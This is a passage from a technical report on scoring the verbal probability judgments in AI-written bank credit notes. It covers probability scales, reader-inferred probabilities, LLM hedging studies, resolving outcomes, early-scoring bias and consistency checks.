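The record for Northfield's covenant breach still has the word "likely", but scoring requires a number. A validator who instead marked the claim right if Northfield breaches and wrong if it doesn't would count some good forecasts as mistakes and ignore how confident the author was.

Suppose two AI systems flag the same twenty borrowers. One calls a covenant breach "likely" for each of them, the other calls it "almost certain", and fourteen breach. Marking each judgment right or wrong gives both systems 70%. If "likely" means 70% and "almost certain" means 95%, the first system has an average Brier score of 0.21 and the second has a worse score of 0.27, because 95% was far too high for the six borrowers that kept their covenants.

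For a single note, the score depends heavily on which number the validator picks:

| Reading of "likely" | Brier score if Northfield breaches | Brier score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 85% | 0.02 | 0.72 |

The choice of probability matters less over many notes. If 70% of the borrowers whose breach was called "likely" do breach, the average score is 0.21 when the validator reads the word as 70%, and about 0.23 at either 55% or 85%. The difference is 0.0225, the square of the 15-point gap between the reading and the observed frequency. Though small, it is larger than the 0.020 by which the system beat the clerk in the earlier example.

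### Sherman Kent and the official scales

In March 1951 a US National Intelligence Estimate concluded that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent sat on the board that approved the wording. According to *Words of Estimative Probability*, his 1964 article for the CIA, a State Department official asked him what odds the board had in mind. Kent answered about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, although they had all agreed to the sentence.

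Kent and a colleague drew up a table that tied five phrases to ranges of probability. They reserved "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and banned combinations such as "serious possibility". The scheme never became compulsory in Kent's time, and Kent himself was slightly inconsistent. His table puts "probably not" at about 30% and he lists "unlikely" as a synonym, but his note to readers defines "unlikely" as about one chance in four.

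American intelligence agencies now have a compulsory scale. ODNI's *ICD 203*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires analysts to express likelihood in one of two parallel sets of seven terms. *ICD 203 Seven-Point Probability Scale* (2026) reproduces the ranges, which overlap only partly with Kent's:

| Directive | Range | Kent's nearest phrase | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
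| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 87–99% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | | |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Probable | 63–87% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Chances about even | 40–60% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Probably not | 20–40% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | | |
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Almost certainly not | 2–12% |

All three readings of the Northfield note therefore have official support. The directive allows 55% and 70%, and Kent's table allows 70% and 85%.

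### How widely readers differ

In the 1960s, the CIA surveyed its own readers and found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and some equivalents, but much disagreement on other expressions (Wark, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*). Later experiments found that people interpreted even common words very differently. In a 1983 experiment, people's readings of "likely" ranged from 30% to 80% (cited in Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012, *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*).

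Average interpretations of a probability word vary less than individual ones. The statisticians Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz pooled 20 studies of 52 expressions and found that different populations broadly agreed on most of them. "Possible" was the exception, because some people put it near zero and others near 50%. A validator who wants a number for "likely" should therefore ask several readers and average their answers.

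The implied probability also depends on whether a sentence describes an event happening or being avoided. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, added up the pooled average probabilities that people gave to pairs of opposite words. "Likely" and "unlikely" came to 85%, whereas exact opposites would come to 100%. On those averages, "Northfield is unlikely to avoid a breach" implies a chance of breach 15 percentage points higher than "a breach is likely", although most editors would treat the two as interchangeable.

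### Asking readers what a report implies

Lehner and colleagues, mostly at the research organisation MITRE, studied the probabilities implied by 14 political forecasting documents: nine from the private intelligence firm Stratfor, three from the defence publisher Jane's and two National Intelligence Estimates. They extracted 237 events from these documents, keeping close to the original wording even when it was vague. Experienced readers wrote down the probability that the document implied for each event, setting aside their own opinions, and the researchers averaged these estimates. Separate raters, who saw neither the documents nor the estimates, judged whether the events had happened.

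Three people read all 14 documents. On the 201 events for which all three gave a number, their intraclass correlation was 0.70, where 1 means identical answers and 0 means unrelated ones. One reader's numbers averaged 71% and another's 62%, so some people read the same prose as more confident. The readers disagreed most when the text had no likelihood word. One estimate described Turkey as "determined to eliminate" a Kurdish safe haven in Iraq, and the three readers put the chance that it would do so at 70%, 30% and 50%. Readers asked to infer the chance of a breach from "Refinancing pressure at Northfield is building" would probably differ by a similar amount.

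The raters determined the outcomes of 187 of the events. Of the 51 events that readers had put at around 90%, 41 happened, as did 29 of the 34 at around 80% and 17 of the 29 at around 70%. Across all levels, the average gap between the inferred probability and the observed frequency was 11 percentage points, close to what studies of experts who gave explicit numbers had found.

The error scores looked much worse, with an average distance of 0.356 between probability and outcome, against 0.5 for someone who always answers 50%. Lehner and colleagues attribute this to the choice of events. Analysts leave out the obvious and mostly write about things they expect to happen, so most inferred probabilities fell between 70% and 90%. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who published only forecasts near 75% would have an average distance of about 0.37. Credit notes probably have the same bias, which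 is another reason to apply a fixed list of questions to every note.

For 11 of the documents, readers gave their numbers after the forecast period had ended, so they could have shifted them towards what they knew had happened. Lehner and colleagues checked this with three Stratfor documents that readers saw at the start of the period. The average calibration gap was 13 points for these three and 12 for the others. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because the check covered only 52 events and compared different documents. A bank can avoid the problem by collecting readers' numbers in the week the AI system writes the note.

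The method scores the text as readers understand it. If the AI system uses "likely" for a 55% probability and readers take it to mean 75%, the method scores the forecast as 75%. That seems right for a bank, since the credit officer acts on their own reading of the text. But a poor score can come from poor wording as well as poor forecasting.

The approach also lets researchers compare prose with numerical forecasts without requiring report writers to change how they write. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) took 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports, asked experienced analysts to infer the probabilities, and posted the same events on a prediction market inside the intelligence community.

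### Treating a phrase as a distribution

Averaging readers' numbers hides how much they disagree. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2024) preserves this disagreement by representing each phrase as a beta distribution, a curve over probabilities from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two parameters. The paper fits these curves to surveys of how people read the phrases.

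Suppose a survey of credit officers gives "likely" the curve Beta(7, 3). Its mean is 70%, and it puts 51% of its weight between 60% and 80%, 23% below that range and 26% above. An ordinary calibration check would put the whole Northfield claim at 70%. Wang and colleagues would instead count it as 0.51 of a claim in the middle range, 0.23 of a claim below and 0.26 above. If $w_{nm}$ is the weight that the phrase in claim $n$ puts on range $m$, and $y_n$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not, the observed frequency in that range is

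$$\hat r_m = \frac{\sum_n w_{nm}\,y_n}{\sum_n w_{nm}}.$$

The expected calibration error is then

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \hat p_m\,\lvert \hat r_m - \hat g_m\rvert,$$

where $\hat g_m$ is the average probability that the curves imply within the range and $\hat p_m$ is the range's share of the total weight. Wang and colleagues use 100 ranges. If every phrase stood for a single number, the formulas would reduce to the usual ones.

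To get Brier scores, they draw probabilities at random from each curve. The expected score is the score at the curve's mean plus the curve's variance. For Beta(7, 3) the variance is 0.019, so the Northfield note scores 0.11 after a breach and 0.51 without one, compared with 0.09 and 0.49 for a flat 70%. Vaguer words get worse (higher) scores, which seems fair when the writer could have chosen a clearer one.

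Wang and colleagues tested the method on 2,662 pairs of chest X-ray and CT reports from a Boston hospital, with the two scans in each pair taken within 12 hours of each other. The X-ray report served as the forecast and the more detailed CT report as the answer. An LLM extracted each condition and the certainty phrase attached to it. The curves came from a survey of 142 radiologists. In general, the conditions were present more often than low-certainty phrases such as "possibly" implied, and less often than high-certainty phrases such as "likely" implied. The pattern varied by condition and by radiologist.

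The researchers also worked out which phrase substitutions would reduce the error. For pulmonary edema, or fluid in the lungs, they suggest replacing some uses of "present" and "likely" with "may". A bank could correct an AI system's wording in the same way. The bank would need enough old notes to see how often claims using each phrase proved true, and would have to test the correction on later notes.

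### Judging a text by its readers' forecasts

Sometimes the confidence in a note comes from the whole text, and no single phrase carries it. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, therefore define calibration through the reader. A reader sees a text $z$, gets a question $x$ and makes a forecast $f(x,z)$. An LLM is linguistically calibrated for that reader if the forecasts are calibrated. For a yes-or-no question this means

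$$\Pr\big(Y=1 \mid f(x,z)=p\big)=p \quad\text{for every } p.$$

A bank would check the forecasts of credit officers who had read the notes. The question they answer comes from outside the text, whereas Lehner and colleagues took their events from the documents. This approach suits a fixed list of questions, and the sentence about refinancing pressure can affect the score by influencing the reader's forecast.

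Band and colleagues used the definition to train an LLM, Llama 2 7B. They first sampled many answers to the same prompt and used another LLM to merge them into one paragraph whose stated confidence reflected how often each claim appeared. They trained Llama to imitate these paragraphs, then rewarded it with the logarithm of the probability that a reader assigned to the correct answer. This reward is a proper score, like the Brier score, and its best possible value is zero. If a reader took the Northfield note to mean a 70% chance of a breach, the reward would be −0.36 after a breach and −1.20 without one. Because the training needed many readings, two small models simulated the reader. One listed the possible answers in a text and the other assigned their probabilities.

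In tests with human and simulated readers, the trained model was better calibrated than versions trained only to be factual, and about as accurate or better. The improvement carried over to science questions, biomedical questions and biographies. But these questions had settled answers, and the researchers told readers to ignore what they already knew, which credit officers will not do. If an officer discounts every warning from the AI system, the officer's forecasts could be too low even when the system's notes are well calibrated, and the bank would have to decide whether to retrain the system or the officer.

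### How LLMs use these words

LLMs now write some of the notes and may read some of them in place of people. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared the probabilities LLMs assign to such words with those from a survey of 123 people. GPT-4 differed from the people on 12 of 17 expressions, and its median for "likely" was 15 points away from theirs.

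Newer models' numbers are closer to people's. Petridis and colleagues tested 19 LLMs, the newest of them GPT-5.5, on 11 expressions. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, but gave most of them somewhat higher numbers. "Possible" averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people. The researchers also gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked in a separate query what number the word stood for. On average, the second number differed from the original by 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5, 15 for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 28 for Llama 3 8B, which is worse than answering 50% every time.

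A strong LLM might therefore replace some of the human readers in the inferred-probability method. However, Petridis and colleagues cite earlier work by Belem and colleagues in which LLMs gave the same phrase a higher number when they judged the statement it described to be true. This effect was much stronger in LLMs than in people. An LLM that has information about Northfield's breach may read "likely" as 85%, which would improve the note's score even though the note itself is no better.

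Choosing a word for a known probability is a related skill. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil gave each of nine LLMs lists of 100 probability estimates for one event and asked it to pick from seven likelihood terms. GPT-5.4 always chose the same word for the same input, and its choices were on average 8 points from the midpoints of expert scales. Most of the others were off by 24 to 41 points, and most of these were small models. The models generally tended to overstate the likelihood.

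All nine did badly when asked how certain the estimate was. They answered "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain" almost regardless of whether the 100 estimates agreed closely or varied widely. A credit officer who reads two notes in which a breach is rated likely may therefore get little help in telling which one is based on solid evidence.

In ordinary use, an LLM isn't given a probability to express, so its words have to reflect its own confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, estimated that confidence for 13 LLMs by asking each question repeatedly and counting how often the new answers contradicted the original. They then averaged the estimated confidence for each hedging phrase. This allows a model to give "perhaps" its own meaning, as long as it uses the word consistently.

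The models were fairly consistent within one kind of task. The average confidence behind each phrase on one set of questions predicted the confidence behind it on similar questions with errors of 0.08 to 0.16, on a scale from zero to one. On different kinds of questions, the errors rose to between 0.12 and 0.29, and GPT-5's rose from 0.11 to 0.26. Different phrases also had similar average confidence, and much of the apparent consistency in their ranking came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences, the rank correlation between tasks for the LLM Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27.

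*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reviews other work with similar findings. Training may improve the match between an LLM's words and its confidence. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues report an improvement from the method in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), which ties an LLM's hedges to published data on how people interpret such phrases. But confidence measured by repetition shows only how stable the LLM's answers are, so forecasts can be inaccurate even when the words match the confidence.

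A bank should use credit notes to work out what probability a system's "likely" stands for, because a conversion table based on trivia questions could be very inaccurate. It should repeat this work when the vendor changes the model.

### Requiring a number

The obvious remedy is to make the AI system put a probability beside every judgment, so that no translation is needed. This is especially useful for credit risk, because most borrowers have a small chance of breaching a covenant and the official vocabulary is coarse for small probabilities. Under the American directive, "very unlikely" covers both a borrower with a 6% chance of a breach and one with an 18% chance, although the second is three times as risky. A validator who scored both at the midpoint of the range would lose the distinction between them, which a system needs to make to beat the clerk.

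LLMs can be better calibrated when they state their confidence in phrases rather than numbers. Wang and colleagues asked three leading LLMs of 2024 to answer questions and state their confidence either as a probability or as a phrase. On science questions, GPT-4o's calibration error was 0.18 with probabilities and 0.07 with phrases, and the other two models also did better with phrases. GPT-4o had supplied both the phrases and their meanings, and much of the improvement depended on that choice. In a separate comparison, phrases and meanings from a survey of people gave errors of about 0.2 for all three models, roughly twice the errors with GPT-4o's list. Current models may behave differently, so a bank should test both formats on its own notes.

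Objections about the prose go back to Kent's colleagues, whom he called "poets". They accused him of giving language a bogus precision, and wanted to keep phrases such as "may well" to suggest odds when the evidence can't support a figure. Kent thought this was fudging, but he conceded that sticking to his five phrases would have restricted the writing intolerably. Forecasters likewise told Lehner and colleagues that demands for clarity kept them from expressing what they meant and that numbers mislead readers.

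Some of this is special pleading by people who don't want to be scored, but requiring a number could also change what gets written. An AI system told to quantify everything may drop a useful warning that has no natural probability, such as the one about refinancing pressure, or attach an invented 60% to it. Requiring a number also rules out Kent's "possible", which means that something matters and nobody can estimate the odds. The system should be able to answer "no estimate", and the bank should count how often it does.

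A reasonable compromise is to require numbers only for the fixed list of questions, keep them in a separate record beside the note, and let the note itself use words. To check that the words and numbers agree, the bank can show a few readers only the note and ask what probability it implies for each question.

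## Establishing the outcome when it arrives late or never

The bank now has a dated record of each claim, with a probability and a resolution rule that someone has to apply. For Northfield's covenant, that means opening four compliance certificates on 31 August 2027, fourteen months after the AI system wrote the note. Reading the certificates is mostly easy, but the long wait causes more trouble.

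### Who decides whether a claim came true

Outcomes are easiest to establish from records that are already kept for other purposes. A bank's own systems show whether a borrower missed a payment or dropped a rating grade, and anyone with a data terminal can look up a bond spread. Claims about the wider world, such as the loss of Northfield's largest customer, require a search for evidence, which either a person or an LLM with web access can do.

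Bosse and colleagues measured how well LLMs establish outcomes, using the 1,499 questions their agents had written. Three agents built on Gemini 3 Pro, one with a different prompt from the other two, looked for each answer online. On the 131 questions where they disagreed, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 acted as tiebreaker. An expert forecaster then settled 100 randomly chosen questions by hand and found four errors. The agents had given one false "yes" and one false "no", and had answered two questions they should have annulled because the permitted sources had no data. With a sample of 100, the true error rate could be from about 2% to 10%. For comparison, answering "no" to every question would have matched about 71% of the agents' final answers.

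The agents had trouble with web forms, pages that load data only after a click, and figures deep in long PDFs. They also struggled to establish that something had not happened. One question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list. The Gemini agents got it wrong because they took a lack of search results as evidence that nothing had changed. That inference is sound for an event as widely reported as an invasion, but not for changes to an obscure list.

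Covenant breaches resemble the sanctions list because lenders and borrowers often keep them private. An LLM that relies on web searches would probably miss many of them, which would make any forecasting system that gives low probabilities look more accurate than it is. The evidence is in the loan file, often in PDFs of the kind the agents misread, so a person should check the figures.

The expert needed 13 minutes per question on average, even with AI assistance. At that rate, three questions on each of 250 borrowers would take about 160 hours, or four weeks for one person. A bank that finds this too expensive could have a person check every claim that an LLM marks as true, every claim on which two LLMs disagree, and a random sample of the rest. The sample would also provide the error rate needed to correct the scores.

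The second LLM should be a different model, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. The two Gemini agents with identical prompts disagreed on 70 questions, while the third agent disagreed with each of them on about 100. All three tended to trust search snippets, and without the tiebreaker they would have annulled nothing. It also seems wise to withhold the note and its probability from whoever settles the claim, because someone who knows that the system put the chance of a breach at 90% may read an ambiguous certificate as evidence of a breach.

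### Revised figures, disputes and conditions that never occur

Suppose Northfield's December certificate shows debt at 3.9 times earnings, just under the limit of 4.0. In March the auditors reduce the earnings figure, which raises the ratio to 4.2. The lenders saw and acted on the first ratio, but the second describes the company more accurately.

Economic statistics have the same problem. US government statisticians first estimated that the economy shrank at an annual rate of 3.8% in the last quarter of 2008, and later revised this to more than 8%. A forecast of "a fall of more than 5%" was false by the first estimate but is true by the current one. A resolution rule should specify which release counts, or set a date on which to read the latest figure. The Northfield rule already sets 31 August 2027 as the date, but it should also state that a restated certificate replaces the original.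 Revisions after that date then don't reopen the claim.

Disputes are harder to plan for. Northfield might argue that the cost of closing a factory should not count against its earnings, and the argument could last for years. The rule can name a party whose decision is final for scoring, such as the agent bank that administers the loan. Otherwise, two people can judge the claim separately, and a third can decide if they disagree.

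If nobody can settle a claim, the usual remedy is to annul it. This is harmless when the reason has nothing to do with the forecast, as when a US government shutdown stopped the data collection for one of the questions that Bosse and colleagues' expert checked. But annulling claims because a compliance certificate is missing can bias the breach rate, since borrowers in trouble are more likely to file late. Suppose the validator settles 90 of 100 claims, finds eight breaches and annuls the other ten claims for lack of a certificate. The breach rate among the settled claims is 9%, but the validator should report that the rate for all 100 could be from 8% to 18%.

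Some claims depend on a condition, such as "if interest rates stay high, Northfield will breach". If rates fall, the forecast is neither right nor wrong. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) allows such questions a third outcome, "none", alongside true and false. Under elementary logic, the claim would count as true whenever rates fell, and the system would get credit for a forecast that was never tested.

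Leaving void claims unscored creates a loophole, though, because a system that attaches an unlikely condition to every warning will rarely be scored. The bank can report each system's share of void claims. It can also ask for the probability of the condition itself and score that probability whether or not rates stay high.

### The bias from scoring early

Managers will want results before the deadline, but scoring only the claims resolved so far can be badly misleading. A claim that something will happen by the end of December can come true in February, but it can't fail until December ends.

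Suppose that on 1 January an AI system gives each of 100 weak borrowers a 30% chance of breaching a covenant by 31 December. Thirty of them do breach, at an even pace through the year, so the system is perfectly calibrated. A second system gives each borrower a 90% chance. By the end of June, 15 borrowers have breached and the claims about the other 85 are still open.

| Stated chance of breach | Brier score on the 15 claims resolved by 30 June | Brier score on all 100 claims at year-end |
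|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.57 |

In June the rival looks almost perfect, and the good system looks worse than someone who always answers 50%. By the end of the year the ranking has reversed. Adding more borrowers would not correct the June ranking, because every claim resolved by then is a breach.

The safe remedy is to group claims by deadline and score a group only when the deadline has passed for every claim in it. A bank can learn something sooner by keeping all 100 borrowers in the calculation. If the risk is constant through the year, a 30% chance by December implies a 16% chance by the end of June ($1-\sqrt{0.7}$), so the first system predicted about 16 breaches by then. The rival's 90% implies 68. With 15 actual breaches, the rival's forecasts already look far too high. However, the assumption of constant risk comes from the validator, so it would be better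 to have the system give a probability for each quarterly test date when it writes the note.

Outcomes are also missing for borrowers who leave. If a company repays its loan in April, the bank never learns whether it would have breached in October. Standard statistical methods handle this by counting each borrower only for as long as the bank can observe it. The simplest methods assume that leaving is unrelated to risk, which is doubtful here because healthy companies can refinance elsewhere more easily.

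### When the model is replaced first

The bank must wait 26 months for its first complete annual set of results, and by then it may be using a different model. The wait consists of a year of notes, a one-year horizon and two months for the last certificates.

The bank can preserve part of the evidence in a log that the team responsible for the system can't alter. For each note, the log should hold the full text, the extracted records and probabilities, the prompt, the documents the system read, the model version and the date. The bank can then score the forecasts the system made before anyone knew the outcome, even if the model no longer exists. Without the log, people would have to reconstruct old forecasts from memory or from edited credit memos.

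Saved inputs can also help test a newer model. Bosse and colleagues forecast in two stages. GPT-5 agents gathered evidence in October 2025, and a separate LLM call turned it into probabilities. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro later that year, the researchers gave it GPT-5's saved evidence and the date it was collected. Gemini's Brier score was 0.134, against 0.149 for GPT-5. A bank could do the same with saved credit files, provided the new model has not learned the outcomes in training, a risk that affects all replays of past events.

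A bank can't tell from the log whether the new model forecasts as well as the old one, but it could run both versions on the same files for a few months before the switch. If their probabilities of a breach typically differ by two or three percentage points, the old model's record is probably a fair guide to the new one, but if they differ by twenty, the record has little bearing on the new model. A bank could also run a model whose weights it holds and leave it unchanged until its claims can be checked. It would then be testing the same model it still uses, though that model would be ageing.

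### Early-warning measures and shorter horizons

In the 2011 attachment to SR 11-7, American supervisors told banks to backtest models with long forecast horizons, and to evaluate them over shorter periods as well because the data take so long to accumulate. They also asked for "early warning" metrics that start measuring performance very soon after a model's introduction, and for an analysis of trends. They said these measures complement a backtest but do not replace it.

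In the covering letter, the Federal Reserve called for more attention to a model's limitations when a lack of data limits a bank's ability to validate it. It said senior management should know about those limitations and suggested steps such as restricting the model's use. The 2026 text from the Federal Reserve and OCC that replaced this guidance does not mention long horizons or early warnings. Under it, the form of outcomes analysis depends on the model's objectives, its methodology and the available data.

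The most direct early measure is a claim with an earlier deadline. Besides the chance of a breach within a year, the system could state the chance that Northfield fails its first quarterly test on 30 September. If the bank allows the same two months for the certificate, it would know the result by the end of November.

The drawback is that fewer things happen in three months. An annual breach rate of 8% corresponds to about 2% a quarter if the risk is constant, so 250 borrowers would produce about five breaches instead of twenty. Over short periods, a forecaster can also do well simply by predicting no change. Bosse and colleagues noticed that when a large institution had announced plans to do something, questions about whether it would happen within three months almost always resolved "no". A system could get these right without being able to tell which plans would eventually succeed.

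A bank can get more information from events that are common and tend to come before a breach. For example, the system could forecast whether Northfield's debt will rise above 3.7 times earnings by September, or whether the company will ask for a waiver. The bank can check its old loan files to see how often borrowers with a ratio above 3.7 went on to breach. If 40% did, compared with 5% of other borrowers, the September ratio is a useful early outcome. But it tests only how well the system forecasts the ratio. A system that does this well may still be poor at predicting which of the companies above 3.7 will recover.

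### Logical consistency

A validator can check forecasts against each other on the day an AI system makes them. If the system gives a 70% chance of a breach at Northfield and, in a separate query, a 45% chance of no breach, at least one forecast must be wrong because the two add up to 115%.

Paleka and colleagues built ten checks of this kind. They measure a violation by the profit that a bettor could be sure of making against someone who offered the forecaster's probabilities as prices. For an event with stated probability $p$ and its opposite with stated probability $q$, the guaranteed profit is

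$$V=-2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)}+\sqrt{(1-p)q}\right).$$

The formula gives zero when $p$ and $q$ add up to one. For 70% and 45% it gives 0.024, or about two cents in a market with a one-dollar subsidy. Paleka and colleagues count 0.01 or more as a failure, which is roughly the value for 50% and 60%.

Another check is whether a system's conditional probabilities are consistent. If it gives a 70% chance of a breach and a 20% chance of a default after a breach, it must give a 14% chance of both. An answer of 25% fails the check.

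The checks are valuable if consistent forecasters are also accurate. Paleka and colleagues compared violations with Brier scores across LLM forecasters from 2024. The correlation for the conditional check was 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. The correlation for the check on opposites was much lower, at 0.60 on the first set and −0.36 on the second, where more consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. Combining all ten checks gave correlations between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure.

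These figures come from a small group of forecasters, and part of the correlation exists because more capable LLMs do better at both tasks. The forecasters' error rates on a general knowledge exam also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.38 and 0.55. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question would pass several of the checks. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted one LLM's forecasts to remove contradictions, they did not become reliably more accurate.

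Newer LLMs still give inconsistent forecasts on related questions. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of reconciling such forecasts from GPT-5.1, which had access to news searches. An LLM without special training made the answers perfectly consistent but worsened the Brier score by 4%. Adjusting each set of answers mathematically to make it consistent improved the score by 3%. Their own method, which uses a small LLM that reads the reasoning behind each forecast, improved the score by 9% and removed most of the inconsistency. Without that reasoning, the improvement fell to 3%. The small LLM was trained partly on questions with known outcomes, so a bank using this method would still have to wait for outcomes.

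A failed consistency check is useful on the first day because it proves that something is wrong. Passing proves much less, because a system that overestimates every retailer's risk by the same logic can still produce perfectly consistent forecasts.

Consistency checks are also one of the few ways to test claims whose outcomes are many years away. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 such checks, built from 900 questions that resolve by 2028.

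### Forecasting what good forecasters will say

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed a substitute outcome for questions that nobody can settle. They divide forecasters with strong track records into two separate groups, ask each person to predict the other group's median forecast, and pay larger prizes for closer predictions.

A bank could adapt this by scoring its AI system against a panel of its most accurate credit officers. If the system gives Northfield a 70% chance of a breach and the panel's median is 55%, the squared error is 0.0225. The bank can calculate the score as soon as the panel answers. Like the reviews that validators already use, the score still measures agreement with people, but these people were chosen for their past accuracy.

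The method depends on what forecasters expect of each other. Karger and colleagues describe three people who win a prize only if they all give the same forecast of pandemic deaths over the next century. They could agree on zero without doing any work, on 100 million after a quick search, or on 500 million after serious modelling. Once they agree, none of them gains by changing their answer alone, so they can stay with an answer that took little or no work. But if everyone knows that one of the three always does the work, and expects careful work to lead to the same answer, the others have to do it too in order to win.

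*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, describes a randomised experiment in which people scored this way were about as accurate as people scored against real outcomes. The first group was very slightly less accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant. It also spent as much time and consulted as many sources as the second group. Both groups were more accurate than a control group with no incentive for accuracy. However, the participants were predicting the answers of separately recruited "superforecasters", people with exceptional records, rather than those of a parallel group like their own, so the experiment tested a simpler arrangement than the full method.

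For credit work, the main weakness of reciprocal scoring is how it treats private information. If an AI system finds a worrying footnote that nobody on the panel has read, it will score better by ignoring the footnote, even though such discoveries make the system worth having. Karger and colleagues propose using large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the footnote, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%, but for a panel of five credit officers it is 59%.

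The method is more attractive where no outcome will ever exist, as with the effect of an action the bank did not take. Comparing ordinary conditional forecasts doesn't isolate that effect. Karger and colleagues give the example of mask mandates, which governments may impose because deaths are already high. A forecaster who believes that masks save lives can therefore still expect more deaths with a mandate than without one. To avoid this problem, Karger and colleagues ask forecasters what would happen if the policy took effect immediately and everything else stayed the same. Nobody can observe the answer, but forecasters can predict each other's estimates, and panels of superforecasters did this for 13 American pandemic policies. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend scoring forecasters this way on long-range questions, as a supplement to scoring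 their objective accuracy.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies a related approach directly to text, giving an answer a higher score when reading it helps an LLM predict other participants' answers. This doesn't require a known outcome either, but a mistake that all the participants share could still help predict their answers and so raise the score.

### Explanation Quality Markers

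The last substitute is the rationale, a short explanation that forecasters often write for their number. A reader might hope to tell from it whether the forecast is any good. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 55,463 rationales from a tournament that a US intelligence research agency funded from 2011 to 2015. Each rationale had at least ten words, addressed a yes-or-no question about world events, and came with the forecaster's probability.

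The researchers described sixty patterns of reasoning, which they call Explanation Quality Markers. Some ought to help, such as using past cases to work out a base rate, and others ought to hurt, such as "Extreme Confidence" or reducing a complicated situation to a single cause. GPT-4o read each rationale with its question, date and probability, and scored every pattern from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present). The scoring cost about $400. The researchers dropped ten patterns that hardly ever appeared, combined the rest into one score using a regression, and tested that score on data held back from the fitting.

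The researchers measured accuracy in two ways. For each forecast, they subtracted its Brier score from the Brier score of the median of the 11 preceding forecasts, which adjusts for the question's difficulty. For each forecaster with at least ten rationales, they averaged performance relative to other people over a season. As a benchmark, they built a second score from older text-analysis methods, such as counting words that express emotion.

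| Score and data | Correlation with accuracy, per forecast | Correlation with accuracy, per forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Markers, original tournament | .19 | .51 |
| Older text methods, original tournament | .06 | .39 |
| Markers, rationales that people also rated | .23 | .50 |
| Human ratings, same rationales | .07 | .40 |
| Markers, new study | .16 | .46 |
| Human ratings, new study | .19 | .33 |

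The markers clearly beat the older methods, but the comparison with people is closer. In the original tournament, other forecasters rated how useful some of the rationales were, and their ratings mostly followed length. The square root of the word count correlated at .62 with the ratings but hardly at all with forecast accuracy. The raters also gave almost no weight to extreme confidence, although it was one of the best signs of a poor forecast. But the raters were at a disadvantage, because they saw only the rationale. GPT-4o also saw the probability, and one of the most useful markers is whether the two agree.

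GPT-4o could have known how events from 2011 to 2015 turned out and marked down reasoning that led to the wrong answer. Karvetski and colleagues checked for this in the new study by applying the same formula, without refitting it, to 42,809 rationales on questions that resolved in summer 2025, after the model's training data ended. The correlations fell only slightly. On single forecasts, human ratings of helpfulness did a little better than the markers this time.

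The markers are most useful for identifying weak forecasts and forecasters. When the researchers sorted forecasts into nine equal groups by score, accuracy improved sharply from the lowest group to the third and then barely changed. For forecasters, accuracy kept improving further up the scale, but still improved most at the bottom. A track record is better evidence when one exists, because a forecaster's accuracy in one season correlated at .70 with accuracy in the next, compared with .55 for the markers.

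A correlation of .19 means that the score accounts for less than 4% of the variation in the accuracy of single forecasts. If scores and accuracy followed a bell-shaped distribution, the higher-scoring of two forecasts would be the more accurate one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With the correlation of .51 for forecasters, the higher-scoring of two forecasters would be the more accurate one about 67% of the time. The correlation is higher for forecasters because averaging over many forecasts removes much of the luck in individual outcomes.

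A bank could reasonably use such scores to choose which analysts' notes to review, for example by averaging the scores over each analyst's last thirty notes and reviewing the analysts in the lowest third. It could not use them to certify the Northfield note, because that note meets the ten-word minimum but gives no reasons for its forecast, so there is little to score.

Applying the markers to AI systems requires more caution because this evidence comes from forecasting studies of people. A person who mentions a base rate has probably looked one up, whereas an LLM can add base rates and caveats to any note on request, whether or not they influenced the forecast. The stronger correlation also comes from comparing hundreds of forecasters, and a bank that uses one AI system for all its notes has only one. The bank could compare that system with other models or its own analysts, but it could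 not infer from a high average score how often the system's warnings come true.

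## Scoring rules for text that reward honest reporting

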